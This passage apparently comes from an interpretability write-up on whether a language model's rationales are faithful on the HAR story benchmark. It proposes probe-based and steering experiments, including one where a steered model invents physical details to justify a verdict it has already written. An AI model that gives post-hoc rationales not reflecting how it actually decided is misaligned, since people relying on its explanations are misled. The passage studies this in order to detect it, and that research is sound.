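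A rationale could still be true if the model chose its answer before writing it. When Cox and colleagues translated their probes' directions into words, they often got general concepts such as "impossible" instead of "yes" or "no". In the Mary stories, such a concept could come from the donut being in the trash, the same detail the rationale cites.

HAR also allows a cleaner steering experiment because the model chooses before it justifies. A researcher could steer the model towards the wrong story and stop once it has written its verdict. Any invented physical states would then come from the model's attempt to justify the verdict rather than from continued steering. To explain an unsteered choice, the researcher could trace the features that raised the probability of "Story B" and see whether they concern discarded food, the sentence that differs between the stories, or simply Story B's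 position as the second story. At present, this tracing would produce case studies, not a score for the whole benchmark.
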